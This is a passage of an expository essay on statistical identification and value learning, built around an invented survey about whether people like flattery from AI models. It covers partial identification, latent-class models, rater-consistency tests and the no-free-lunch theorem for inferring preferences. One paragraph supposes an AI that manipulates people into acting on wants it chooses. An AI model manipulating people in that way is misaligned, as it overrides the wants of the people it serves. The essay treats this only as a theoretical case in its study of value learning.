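Another of Gustafson's examples is closer to the flattery survey. It compares the rate of some outcome in two groups when the records of that outcome may be wrong. In one model, the records are perfect. In the other, they are right at least 85% of the time, both for people with the outcome and for people without it. If the two models start out equally likely, unlimited data can raise the probability of perfect records close to 100% but can't lower it below about 42%, even if the records are in fact unreliable.

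When records were never perfect, giving some weight to the possibility that they were made the typical error in the estimate 45% larger, averaged over many simulated cases. In simulations where records were perfect about half the time, it made the error 25% smaller. Whether a company should expect a larger or smaller error depends on how often people answer honestly, which is what the company was trying to find out.

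Economists have known this result for decades. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, observes that a Bayesian with a proper prior can always analyse a model the data don't identify, but that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the data leave the prior beliefs unchanged. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, add that a prior linking an unidentified quantity to an identified one can make the data informative about both. This happened to the odds in the flattery survey. The company's prior on p linked the hiding rate to the share of yeses, so learning q shifted its belief about h. The shift is legitimate if the company has good grounds for the link. Otherwise, it only repeats the company's guess about p and makes it seem more authoritative.

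The same thing happens if the company allows the hiding rate to be anything between 0 and 0.5, rather than one of two values. Suppose it considers all those rates equally likely, all values of p equally likely, and the two independent. Even with unlimited answers, 20% of them yes, its belief about p will still be spread from 20% to 40%, with an average of about 29%. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, derive how such beliefs behave in large samples. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, extends the work to a wider class of models, in which the data again determine only a region and the prior determines how belief is distributed inside it.

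A reader who saw only the company's summary could easily miss this. The summary might report an average of 29% and a 90% interval from 20.7% to 38.6%, which looks like an ordinary estimate and margin of error. Yet 20% and 40% lie outside the interval and fit the answers exactly as well as 29% does. Some Bayesian methods avoid this problem by estimating the range of values that fit. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) gives conditions under which belief concentrates on that whole range as data accumulate. Applied to the flattery survey, with the hiding rate capped at a half and no false claims, such a method would report 20% to 40% without choosing a value within that range.

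## Whether more feedback can test the assumption

The company in the flattery survey asked each person one question. If it asked each person several, it could, under certain conditions, use the pattern of their answers to work out both how many people like flattery and how often they hide it. This is a serious objection to the claim that feedback can't test a concealment model, because it rests on a mathematical result that statisticians have used for decades.

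Dawid and Skene developed the method in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) for patient records, which often contain errors. It estimates how often each observer is wrong without knowing the patient's true answer. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), the same model has become widely used to combine labels that many people give to the same data. Statisticians call this a latent-class model because it sorts cases into classes that nobody observes directly.

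### What three answers from each person can reveal

Suppose 400 of the company's 1,000 respondents like flattery, and the company asks everyone three yes-or-no questions that all amount to "do you like flattery?" On each question, each of the 400 has a 50% chance of denying it, whatever they said before, and the other 600 always say no. (All the flattery figures in this section are invented.)

Each question gets 200 yeses, as in the original survey. But the answers can form eight patterns, and the 400 people who like flattery are spread evenly over them, 50 to each. So 50 people say yes every time, 300 give mixed answers and 650 say no every time, 600 of them truthfully.

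If the company knew that nobody falsely claims to like flattery, two questions would be enough. The 200 people who said yes to one question must all like flattery, and 100 of them said yes to the other. People who like flattery therefore admit it half the time, so 400 people must like it for 200 to say yes.

Without that knowledge, the company needs all three questions. The shares of the eight patterns add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent. The company has seven unknowns to estimate: the share who like flattery (p), and a hiding rate and a false-claim rate for each question. Two questions would give it only three independent shares to estimate five unknowns.

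Equal counts don't guarantee a unique solution, but in this example we can find the solutions by hand. Let d be the gap between the two groups' chances of saying yes, which is 1 − h − f. If a person's answers are independent once we know whether they like flattery, two answers can be related only through that fact. Their covariance, which measures how far they move together, is then

p(1 − p)d².

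In the survey, 10% of people said yes to both of any two questions, compared with 4% if the answers had been unrelated, so the covariance is 0.06. For three answers, the matching quantity is the average product of their distances from their means. It equals

p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)d³,

and the survey puts it at 0.006. Dividing the square of this quantity by the cube of the covariance eliminates d and leaves

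(1 − 2p)² / (p(1 − p)) = 1/6,

so p is either 40% or 60%.

The 40% solution is the true one, with a hiding rate of 50% and no false claims. In the 60% solution, 600 people like flattery and always deny it, while the 400 who dislike it claim to like it half the time. This is the 40% solution with the labels "likes flattery" and "dislikes flattery" swapped. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) derives general conditions under which three observed variables determine everything except the labels, outside certain special cases.

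Choosing the labels requires an assumption. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ones for crowdsourcing: every worker is right at least half the time, the workers are right at least half the time on average, or one particular worker is right at least half the time. For the flattery company, the assumption that ruled out complete reversal is enough, and it is far easier to defend than a specific hiding rate.

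An and Liu (2020), in *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions*, apply this approach to embarrassing topics and say that it allows misreporting "in an arbitrary form". They reanalysed 1,270 people's answers to three questions: whether they considered themselves heterosexual, whether they were attracted to members of the same sex, and whether they had had a sexual experience with someone of the same sex. They estimate that 11.3% were not heterosexual and that about 29% of this group had called themselves heterosexual. The estimated hiding rate was 47% among Republicans and 26% among Democrats. They obtained these figures without outside information about anyone's orientation.

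Misreporting is "arbitrary" here in that the error rates can take almost any value, but the method restricts how the errors can be related to one another. An and Liu assume that a person's three answers are independent given their true orientation and characteristics such as age, religion and politics. They also assume that the two groups answer each question at different rates, and that the researcher knows which group says yes more often to at least one question. Researchers can use the data to test whether the rates differ, but An and Liu acknowledge that the independence assumption "cannot be tested empirically". In their simulations, the method remained reliable when the leftover correlation between answers was weak, for example below 0.1.

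Their overall estimate is that 100% of non-heterosexual respondents admitted to same-sex attraction. This counts everyone who denied such attraction as heterosexual, including anyone who hid their orientation in all three answers. Some of the 29% may also have hidden nothing, since a person can feel attracted to the same sex and sincerely consider themselves heterosexual.

### People who deny it every time

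Independence means that, among people who like flattery, those who have just denied it are no more likely to deny it the next time they are asked than those who have just admitted it. This is plausible if the denials come from slips of attention, but much less plausible if they come from embarrassment, which doesn't go away between questions.

Suppose again that 400 people like flattery, but 200 of them always deny it and the other 200 always admit it. Then 200 people say yes to all three questions and 800 say no to all three. The answers would be exactly the same if only 200 people liked flattery and everyone was honest, and asking a hundred questions instead of three wouldn't change that.

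In this case, the latent-class calculation runs without error and, once the company has chosen the labels, gives p = 20%, a hiding rate of zero and no false claims. Because the concealers never contradict themselves, the company would conclude that it had measured their honesty and that they always answered truthfully.

Extra questions can partly test independence. Four questions supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so some sets of answers would not fit any model with two groups and independent errors. But the answers of steady concealers fit such a model perfectly. The calculation finds groups of people who answer alike, and the company has to assume that people who answer alike also want the same thing.

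Real respondents probably include both kinds of concealer. Suppose that 150 of the 400 people who like flattery always deny it, while the other 250 deny it 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. Each question again gets 200 yeses. The calculation would give 250 people who like flattery and a hiding rate of 20%, which is correct for those who sometimes deny it but leaves out the 150 who always do. The true figures are 400 people and a hiding rate of 50%.

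The method works better when different people report on the same thing, because their mistakes may have separate causes. Several doctors who examine the same patient may each misread a different symptom. But if the patient falsely tells all of them that he doesn't smoke, their records will all contain the same error. AI raters could also share an error if they were all embarrassed to prefer flattering answers.

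People's misreporting can persist. Bollinger and David (2005), in *I didn't tell, and I won't tell*, compared a US household survey with state records of who received food stamps. Failures to report food stamps were highly correlated across interviews with the same household. They conclude that people have a lasting tendency either to cooperate with surveys or not to. The cause need not be embarrassment, but any lasting cause of misreporting violates the assumption that errors are independent across interviews.

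Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau (2008), in *Good item or bad—can latent class analysis tell?*, checked latent-class estimates directly by comparing them with the university records of alumni who had answered a survey. They report good qualitative results, which suggests that the method can help find bad questions, but it can still get the size of the errors wrong. Yan, Kreuter and Tourangeau (2012), in *Latent class analysis of response inconsistencies across modes of data collection*, cite the alumni study as evidence that these models can understate true error rates.

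In their own study, Yan and colleagues used two similar questions about abortion, one asked by an interviewer and the other answered privately on a computer. They already had evidence that respondents to this survey underreport abortions. With only two questions, they had to make assumptions about the error rates in different subgroups, and most of their models produced implausibly low error rates. Respondents who had an abortion but denied it both times would have this effect, although some of the assumptions about subgroups may also have been wrong.

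*Local Dependence in Latent Class Analysis of Rare and Sensitive Events* calls this kind of dependence between answers the key threat to the method, and says researchers can address it through the design of the study or the model. The flattery company could add to its model a group of people who like flattery and always deny it. But the answers would fit a group of any size from zero to nearly everyone who said no every time, so the company would still have to assume how many people conceal.

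### Consistency tests on AI feedback

AI developers can also ask raters to judge the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues propose this as a way to find out whether feedback used in training reflects real preferences. They distinguish four types of response:

- a non-attitude, which a person gives without having any preference
- a constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot
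- a measurement artifact, which comes from a problem with the task, such as a confused or inattentive rater
- a genuine preference, which may still be weakly formed

They suggest checking whether people's ratings stay similar when an item is shown again later, when its content is reworded, when a pair of answers is reordered, and when different items involve the same value. Genuine preferences should mostly stay the same across these changes.

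Ghafouri and colleagues applied some of these ideas to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people rated replies from AI models, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated at least 15 points apart. By their main count, 19.9% of the PRISM pairs and 35.7% of the PluriHarms pairs differed by that much. In a robustness check on a much larger pool of PRISM pairs, the rate was about 55%, so it depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

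They then examined 44 PRISM cases in which someone gave inconsistent ratings to the same reply. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These proportions don't describe feedback in general, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The classification also relied on their judgement, such as their view that nobody could have a real preference about a routine greeting.

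In PluriHarms, 16.7% of the ratings of equivalent prompts differed by more than 30 points. One person rated the harmfulness of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in another. The analysis used only seven pairs of prompts, and a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five raters. The majority label changed for 17 prompts when the panels were drawn from only the more consistent half of raters instead of everyone, and for 11 when they were drawn from only the less consistent half.

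According to the paper's abstract, this filtering moved average ratings by over 13 points out of 100. But in the detailed results, 13.19 points is the gap between the more consistent half of the raters, who saw more harm, and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, leaving out the less consistent half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points.

It isn't clear that the more consistent raters were more accurate. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully separated mild prompts from severe ones could therefore look less consistent than someone who condemned every prompt on a theme. They leave open whether filtering raters by consistency would improve a reward model.

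Still, simple repeats are useful to developers because they can reveal that some people are answering at random. They are also cheap. In the paper's example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 rating job.

Tests of consistency don't reveal concealment that never varies. A rater who enjoys flattering answers but always marks them down out of embarrassment will give the same rating if she is asked again next week, if the wording changes, or if the answers appear in the opposite order. Her ratings of different flattering answers will also agree. On all four tests, she will look like someone who dislikes flattery.

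Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge a related gap, which is that someone who consistently reads "helpful" differently from the developer can pass every consistency test. They also expect genuine preferences to predict what people choose. If the embarrassed rater uses a flattering assistant at home, that choice could expose her preference, but the developer would need evidence from outside the feedback. Changing who can see her answers might also help, which is the idea behind surveys that protect anonymity.

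Filtering out inconsistent people can even make concealment harder to correct. Suppose again that 400 of 1,000 people like flattery. Of these, 150 always deny it and 250 deny it 20% of the time. After three questions, the company discards everyone who has contradicted themselves. On average, this removes 120 people who like flattery and have admitted it at least once, but keeps all 150 who always deny it. Of the 880 people who remain, 128 said every time that they like flattery, so the reported share falls from 20% to about 15%, while the true share among the original 1,000 is 40%.

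### Asking people whether they were honest

The company could instead ask people directly whether they concealed anything. Suppose it asks the 800 people who said no in the original survey, and 100 of them admit that they like flattery. If nobody has falsely claimed or confessed to liking it, at least 300 people do. To get an exact figure, the company must know how many concealers kept quiet. If half of all concealers confess, there are 200 concealers, and 400 people like flattery in total. If only a quarter confess, there are 400 concealers, and the total is 600.

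The company now needs a hiding rate for the question about hiding. It could ask people whether they answered that question honestly, but it would need a hiding rate for those answers too.

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes this regress in *Normative assumptions*. He considers training a system to discount lies by giving it a database of statements that people have labelled as true, false or misleading. But the labels are human statements too, and if people can mislead about their values, they can also mislead about whether they were telling the truth. Having other people label the statements would mean using one group's opinions and biases to judge another's. A lie detector that relied on outward signs, such as hesitation, would still need reliable examples to learn from.

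Armstrong proposes adding "normative assumptions" to distinguish between accounts of a person's values that predict the same behaviour. To find them, he looks at how people already tell a bias from a real preference. In anchoring, a well-known bias, people offer less for a product after hearing a low but irrelevant number. Armstrong imagines a second version in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer, and a third in which the exchange is also broadcast to the world. The price people offer might change in all three. He would call the effect of the random number a bias and the effect of the broadcast perfectly rational, and he would place the effect of the private insult or compliment somewhere in between.

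He attributes this difference to emotions and to narratives, the stories people tell about themselves and others. Most people's narratives include pride and shame but not a fondness for random numbers. He therefore suggests that people choose the emotions and narratives they consider important before a system starts interpreting what anyone says. They would train the system to recognise these. It would then study people's answers, ask its own questions and get feedback on its conclusions, without anyone having to label individual answers as true or false.

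A system that drew its own categories from human statements might find ones that fit the data well but have little to do with what people care about. Armstrong suspects that choosing the categories in advance would make this less likely, but he reports no experiment. He accepts that the regress remains, because people would teach the system to recognise emotions by labelling examples, and those labels are themselves human answers.

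A reader's comment on the post makes a similar point about money pumps, which are series of choices that steadily cost a person money. Someone who falls for one could be paying for the pleasure of making the choices, though economists often treat it as proof of irrationality. To call it a mistake, we need an account of what sort of thing people care about, and we can't get that from their behaviour alone.

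The flattery company would face the same difficulty if it decided in advance to look for embarrassment. Suppose its system correctly detects embarrassment in 150 of the 800 people who said no. Some may be embarrassed because they like flattery, and others because a stranger has asked them about their vanity. The company's estimate rises to 35% if it counts all 150 as hidden yeses, but stays at 20% if it accepts their answers. Armstrong expects different people and cultures to resolve such ambiguities very differently, so the result would depend on whom the company asked to choose the categories.

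## The no-free-lunch theorem for inferring values

Armstrong's case for normative assumptions rests on a theorem from Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Unlike the flattery company, the observer in this theorem knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so watching longer would add nothing. Even this observer can't work out what the person wants without assuming something about how the person turns wants into actions. The name "no free lunch" comes from older theorems in optimisation, which show that no search method beats any other on average across all possible problems.

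### Behaviour as the output of a planner

In the model, a reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a value between −1 and 1, depending on how much the person wants it. A policy, π, lists what the person actually does in each situation. A planner, p, takes in a reward function and turns it into a policy:

p(R) = π.

The planner includes everything that comes between wanting and doing, such as skill, foresight, forgetfulness and bias. A perfectly rational person's planner would always pick the actions that best serve R. The observer knows π and is trying to infer R, but doesn't know p. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if together they produce it.

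The theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy under some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial. A planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always produce the observed policy, so under that planner any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour.

For someone who says no in the flattery survey but uses a flattering assistant at home, such a planner would be "deny liking flattery and leave it switched on, whatever you want". This is implausible as psychology, but nothing in the person's behaviour contradicts it. The behaviour rules out only planners that could never have produced it, and every other planner fits the behaviour when paired with at least one reward function. The survey equation, with one known share and three unknowns, was underdetermined in a similar way, but there the company also lacked facts.

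### How badly a wrong guess can turn out

An AI that doesn't know what someone wants might at least try to limit the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann measure damage by regret, the difference between the value the person could have got and the value they did get. They use a bound from Tom Everitt and colleagues' 2017 work on corrupted reward signals to show how far caution can help. Whatever policy the AI follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

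An invented example shows where the half comes from. An assistant must choose what share of its replies to a user will be flattering. Each reply is worth 1 to the user if it is the kind they want and −1 if it isn't. If the assistant flatters in 30% of its replies, a user who likes flattery gets an average of −0.4 per reply, which is 1.4 below the best possible. A user who dislikes flattery gets 0.4, which is 0.6 below. These two regrets add up to 2, as they would for any other share, so at least one must be 1 or more, half the worst possible regret of 2. The same argument works in general because a policy's regrets under a reward function and its negative always add up to the gap between the best and the worst policy.

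This result is about the worst case. If the assistant had good reason to be 90% sure that the user liked flattery, it could flatter in every reply and expect a regret of only 0.2, but it could not get that confidence from the user's behaviour alone.

### Why simplicity may not help

Planners that ignore what people want look contrived, and we normally reject contrived explanations. This is Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are more likely to be true, and it is the usual way around no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They then describe three absurd accounts of a person that are nearly as simple as any account can be:

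- The person wants nothing. Every action has a value of zero, and the planner produces the observed behaviour regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do. Each action they take has a value of 1 and every alternative has a value of 0, and the planner picks the highest value.
- The person always does what they want least. Each action they take has a value of −1 and every alternative has a value of 0, and the planner picks the lowest value.

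Suppose the simplest compatible account takes a program of N bits. That program contains a planner and a reward function, so one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", recovers the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three absurd accounts. If all these instructions together take c bits, each absurd account needs at most N + c bits.

An AI that accepted one of these accounts would be useless or harmful. If it assumed that the person wants nothing, it would have no reason to do one thing rather than another. If it assumed that everything they do is exactly what they want, it could never improve on their choices, because it would count even their mistakes as what they wanted. If it assumed that they always do what they want least, it would try to steer them away from everything they do.

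Every sensible account of a person also has a twin that fits the same behaviour, in which the person wants the opposite and consistently acts against that want. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same behaviour as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. In the flattery survey, complete honesty and complete reversal were such a pair. The twin needs at most a few extra instructions, and perhaps none, since "pick the lowest" is no longer than "pick the highest".

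Armstrong and Mindermann prove all this for any language in which short programs can carry out the basic steps. They only conjecture that the sensible account is much more complex than the absurd ones. If the conjecture is false, the sensible account might be among the simplest too, and Occam's razor might select it. Their arguments for the conjecture are mostly qualitative, because anyone who could define "sensible" precisely would probably have solved the problem already.

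Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of someone's wants has to include a great deal of information about people's biases. For example, it must specify how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, which people are affected, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what counts as irrational also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. An account of someone's wants would therefore contain information about whoever drew it up, as well as the information in the behaviour. They add that people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one, although they accept that this is not proof.

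### Concealment inside the planner

The planner can include concealment as well as mistakes. Someone who likes flattery but denies it to an interviewer has a planner that turns the liking into a "no" when another person is listening. The hiding rate and the false-claim rate describe this part of the planner for a whole population, so a concealment model is a partial theory of people's planners. The theorem therefore applies directly, and if an analyst may assume any pattern of concealment, any preferences will fit any reports.

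Concealment could also go into the reward function, as in Kuran's model, which counts reputation among the things people want. The respondent is then perfectly rational. She wants both flattery and the interviewer's good opinion, and by answering "no" she gets the good opinion without losing the flattery. The two descriptions predict the same behaviour but have different implications for an assistant, which should help her keep up appearances if she wants to keep them up, but should act on her liking for flattery if her concern for appearances is a distortion.

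A hypothetical respondent denies liking flattery but keeps it switched on in private. Three different accounts can each explain everything she does. She may like flattery and be ashamed of liking it. She may dislike it but be too weak-willed to change the setting. Or she may have a desire for flattery that she rejects, as a smoker might reject the desire for a cigarette.

| What she does | She likes it and is ashamed | She dislikes it and is weak-willed | She rejects a desire she has |
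|---|---|---|---|
| Tells an interviewer she doesn't like it | She is protecting her reputation | She is telling the truth | She is stating the view she stands by |
| Says the same on an anonymous form | She doesn't trust the form | She is telling the truth | She is stating the view she stands by |
| Keeps it switched on at home | She enjoys it | She keeps putting off the change | The desire wins |
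| Turns down a free lock that would disable it for good | She would lose something she enjoys | She puts this off as well | The desire wins again |

Someone who truly wanted to be rid of flattery should accept the lock, yet her refusal fits all three accounts, and so would her acceptance. A woman who enjoys flattery might accept because she fears that a visitor will see the setting. A weak-willed woman might manage one good decision, and a woman at odds with her own desire might resist it this time. Most people would find some of these explanations more strained than others, especially as they learned more facts, but they would be relying on their sense of how shame and weakness of will usually work, which is an assumption about planners.

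### Missing facts and interpretation

The flattery company can't get its answer for two reasons. First, it doesn't know what its respondents do when nobody is watching, though it could learn this from outside evidence. Second, it doesn't know whether people's private conduct or their public statements show what they value. This is a question of interpretation, and the theorem leaves it open even when the observer knows everything people do.

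Suppose the company obtains accurate records of everyone's settings at home, and they show (again with invented figures) that 450 of the 1,000 respondents keep flattery switched on, including all 200 who said yes. This means 250 people denied liking flattery but use it. If private conduct shows what people value, 45% like flattery and the hiding rate is about 56%. If public statements show what people value, 20% like flattery, nobody has hidden anything, and 250 people have failed to live up to their own standards. The company would still have to choose between these interpretations even if it had perfect records of everything else these people did.

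The company can predict how many customers will leave flattery on from the records alone, but it has to choose an interpretation of those records if it wants to give people what they value.

Normative assumptions fill this second gap, and no one can deduce them from observations. One example in Armstrong's *Normative assumptions* is that people's stated regrets are accurate. If 100 of the 250 told the company they regretted leaving flattery on, the company would use this assumption to count them as disliking it. The estimate would fall from 45% to 35%, as long as the company still judged everyone else by their private conduct. Without the assumption, the regret is just another statement, which people may make out of shame.

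Armstrong also suggests that a theory of rationality is mainly a theory of what shouldn't matter. Nobody thinks a person irrational for preferring cereal at breakfast and curry at lunch, because we accept that the time of day can affect what someone wants. Similarly, the 250 have contradicted themselves if it shouldn't matter who is listening, but have responded sensibly to two different situations if it may. The company can't tell from their behaviour which is right.

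Manipulation raises the same difficulty. A person who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may want the product, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann model an extreme case, in which an AI can make a person act as though they had whatever wants the AI chooses. On one account, the person is still rational and now has those wants. On another, the person's wants are unchanged and the AI has forced the person to act against them. Both accounts predict exactly what the person does with and without the AI's influence.

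If we could look inside people's heads, more would count as fact and less as interpretation. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and decides to stay in the hand. She may want to win his money, or she may want him to win because she hopes to seduce him. Suppose we could read the program she runs. One version estimates her chances of winning from the cards and stays in if they are better than even. The other estimates her chances from Bob's manner and stays in if they are worse than even. Both versions lead to the same action, but it seems we could tell from the program which outcome she wants.

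This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" stands for her chance of winning, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. In the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes finding components of preferences within the brain, because the theorem means we need a definition of preferences that isn't based on behaviour. Even if neuroscience one day established that the woman with the flattering assistant feels both pleasure and disapproval when she uses it, someone would still have to decide which of the two counts as what she wants.

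### The defence of Occam's razor

The unproved conjecture is the weakest point in the case against simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person is complicated, but the person's behaviour is complicated too, so they needed to show that the account is more complicated than the shortest program that produces the behaviour. If people act by applying something like a planner to something like a set of wants, the shortest program might contain both. The absurd accounts are built from the finished behaviour, so they would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, and a search for the shortest account would find the sensible one first.

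The conjecture's defenders can answer that a sensible account describes more than the behaviour, because it also specifies how far the person falls short of what they want in each situation. The absurd accounts give the same shortfall everywhere, so specifying it takes almost no information. Unless a short program can calculate the real shortfalls from the behaviour, the sensible account must be longer than the absurd ones. Nobody has found such a program, but this is fairly weak evidence that none exists.

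Physics faces a similar problem, so the argument against Occam's razor might seem to prove too much. One could explain the history of the universe by putting everything into the initial conditions and leaving the laws empty, or the other way round, yet physicists trust simplicity to find the right division. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives a reason to treat the two cases differently. Two physical theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, but two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour can require an assistant to do opposite things. Physicists do care about what would have happened under other conditions, which they could work out from the right laws. The observer in the theorem already knows what the person would do under all conditions and still cannot infer the person's preferences.

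I would not treat the conjecture as settled, but concealment would remain a problem even if it were false. Occam's razor gives little reason to prefer any of the three accounts of the woman with the flattering assistant. They are about equally simple, since each combines one attitude to flattery with one reason why her words and conduct don't match.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that other versions of simplicity do no better. Penalising slow programs does not remove the account in which the person wants nothing, and it removes the other two only if planners cannot read the code of a reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but would still allow mixtures, such as a person who wants nothing in half of all situations and wants to do exactly what they do in the other half. A reader of *Practical consequences of impossibility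 of value learning* suggests assuming that human values are simple and that people are fairly good at pursuing them. The reply is that the first assumption favours the conclusion that people have no preferences at all, and that the second goes badly wrong if it means treating every departure from rationality as random noise.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Switching from one language to another changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claims about simplicity are clearly false in some languages. A language could use the single symbol "0" for the sensible account of a person and make every other account extremely long.

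They therefore limit the claims to "reasonable" languages, which can express steps such as "pick the highest value" briefly. What counts as brief is a matter of intuition, and they note that defining a reasonable language is a long-standing open problem. The restriction seems fair for ordinary programming languages. But someone could design a language around human motives, with short words for pride, shame and temptation, and the shortest account of the flattery respondent in that language might well be a sensible one. The designer would have to decide which motives deserved short words, and that decision would itself be a normative assumption.

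Language dependence affects only the results about simplicity. Neither the proof that any reward function fits any behaviour nor the bound on regret uses complexity.

### How people manage to read one another

People infer each other's wants all the time, and they often agree. Everyone assumes that a chess champion who loses a piece in a title match has blundered, but if he loses one to his young daughter, we suspect that he let her take it. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* concedes that the theorem can seem to have little practical interest, since other people's wants are usually obvious. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* objects more generally that human intelligence works in the real world, so no theorem of this kind can rule out an intelligence that works at least as well.

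Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people can infer one another's preferences, and they attribute this ability to shared priors. The theorem applies to human observers too, so they must rely on assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond favoring simple explanations. On this view, people's success is compatible with the theorem, and their shared priors are where to look for normative assumptions. An AI could have the same assumptions built in or learn them from the enormous amount of writing in which people explain why others act as they do.

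This seems right, but people can agree about someone and still be wrong. We usually check our reading of a person against what they say and do next, which we interpret with the same assumptions. People may hold different assumptions, for example about what is shameful, and their readings will then differ too. They also agree less about hidden wants than about chess. Friends of the woman with the flattering assistant could easily disagree over whether she was ashamed or weak-willed, and an AI that had learned from all of them would inherit their disagreement.

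*Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* claims that any simple rule for telling biases and preferences apart has to draw on what people judge to be a bias. It adds that programmers who correct an "error" in a system for learning values are often putting their own preferences into it. But it leaves open how extensive these problems are. If a few widely shared assumptions were enough to infer values, the theorem would matter much less in practice than in principle.

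### What researchers assume instead

Recent work on learning from behaviour mostly restricts the planner and then examines how much this helps. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the standard models of how people act on their wants and derive exactly how far real behaviour can depart from each before it leads to wrong conclusions. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, replace the usual assumption that people already act almost optimally with the assumption that they improve with experience. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring wants and show that others can have none. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a result from van der Laan and colleagues that rewards can be identified exactly if the analyst already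 knows some way of behaving whose expected reward is zero in every situation.

Other results repeat the theorem's pattern on a smaller scale. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, and supposes that raters don't always notice what matters. The log-odds of choosing one answer over another are then

η + βΔ,

where Δ is how much better the answer really is, β is how much attention the rater pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency to pick one answer. The comparisons reveal only the total. With no default tendency, a large difference that raters barely notice (Δ = 2, β = 0.5) produces the same choices as a small one that they examine closely (Δ = 0.5, β = 2). Xing proves that any set of rewards fits any set of comparisons if the default tendencies can take any value, and that neither more comparisons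 nor a prior over rewards would solve the problem by itself. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity when people demonstrate a task to a robot, which can't tell a feature they don't care about from one they weren't attending to.

Part of what is missing in Xing's case is factual. In an experiment where 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, their choices carried almost no information about the size of the difference, but their response times carried some. A developer who recorded how long raters took could therefore learn something the ratings don't contain.

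Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *From Observation to Intervention* that changing what happens to people can sometimes also supply missing facts. Their simulated users choose repeatedly between options that succeed or fail, and an observer sees only the choices. Suppose an option succeeds 80% of the time, but a biased user mistakes half of its successes for failures. She experiences a 40% success rate and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option succeeds 40% of the time. If the same holds for every option, the observer cannot distinguish the two users, however many choices they see.

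The observer can then make an option fail several times in a row. A user with confirmation bias, who dismisses bad results when she expects good ones, tends to stay with the option after an unbiased user would have given up. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can identify this bias with arbitrarily little error by forcing enough failures. The observer learns nothing from this test about a user who mistakes half her successes for failures, because she sees real failures just as an unbiased user does.

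Even when the test works, it relies on the model's assumption that both kinds of user want successes and differ only in how they perceive them. Someone who kept choosing an option because she was fond of it could make the same choices as a user with confirmation bias. *The Specification Trap* makes a broader version of this point about systems that use data to estimate people's utility functions, describing the assumption that people have such functions as a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice. In its example, a person's ranking of one answer above another may reflect a deep conviction, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding or an attempt to influence the AI.

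## Survey designs that protect the respondent

Instead of guessing how many people hide a liking for flattery, the company could try to remove their reason for hiding it. Survey researchers have developed ways of asking a question so that nobody can tell how a particular person answered it, while the answers as a whole still show how common a preference is. These designs help only if people understand the protection, trust it and follow the instructions. (All figures about flattery in this section are invented.)

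### Counts and coin tosses

List experiments, which Hatz and Randahl simulated, are one such design. Suppose the company asks 500 randomly chosen people how many of four ordinary statements, such as "I use an AI assistant at work", apply to them, and asks another 500 about the same four plus "I like an AI assistant to flatter me". If the average counts are 2.0 and 2.3, the fifth statement accounts for the extra 0.3, which implies that 30% of people like flattery.

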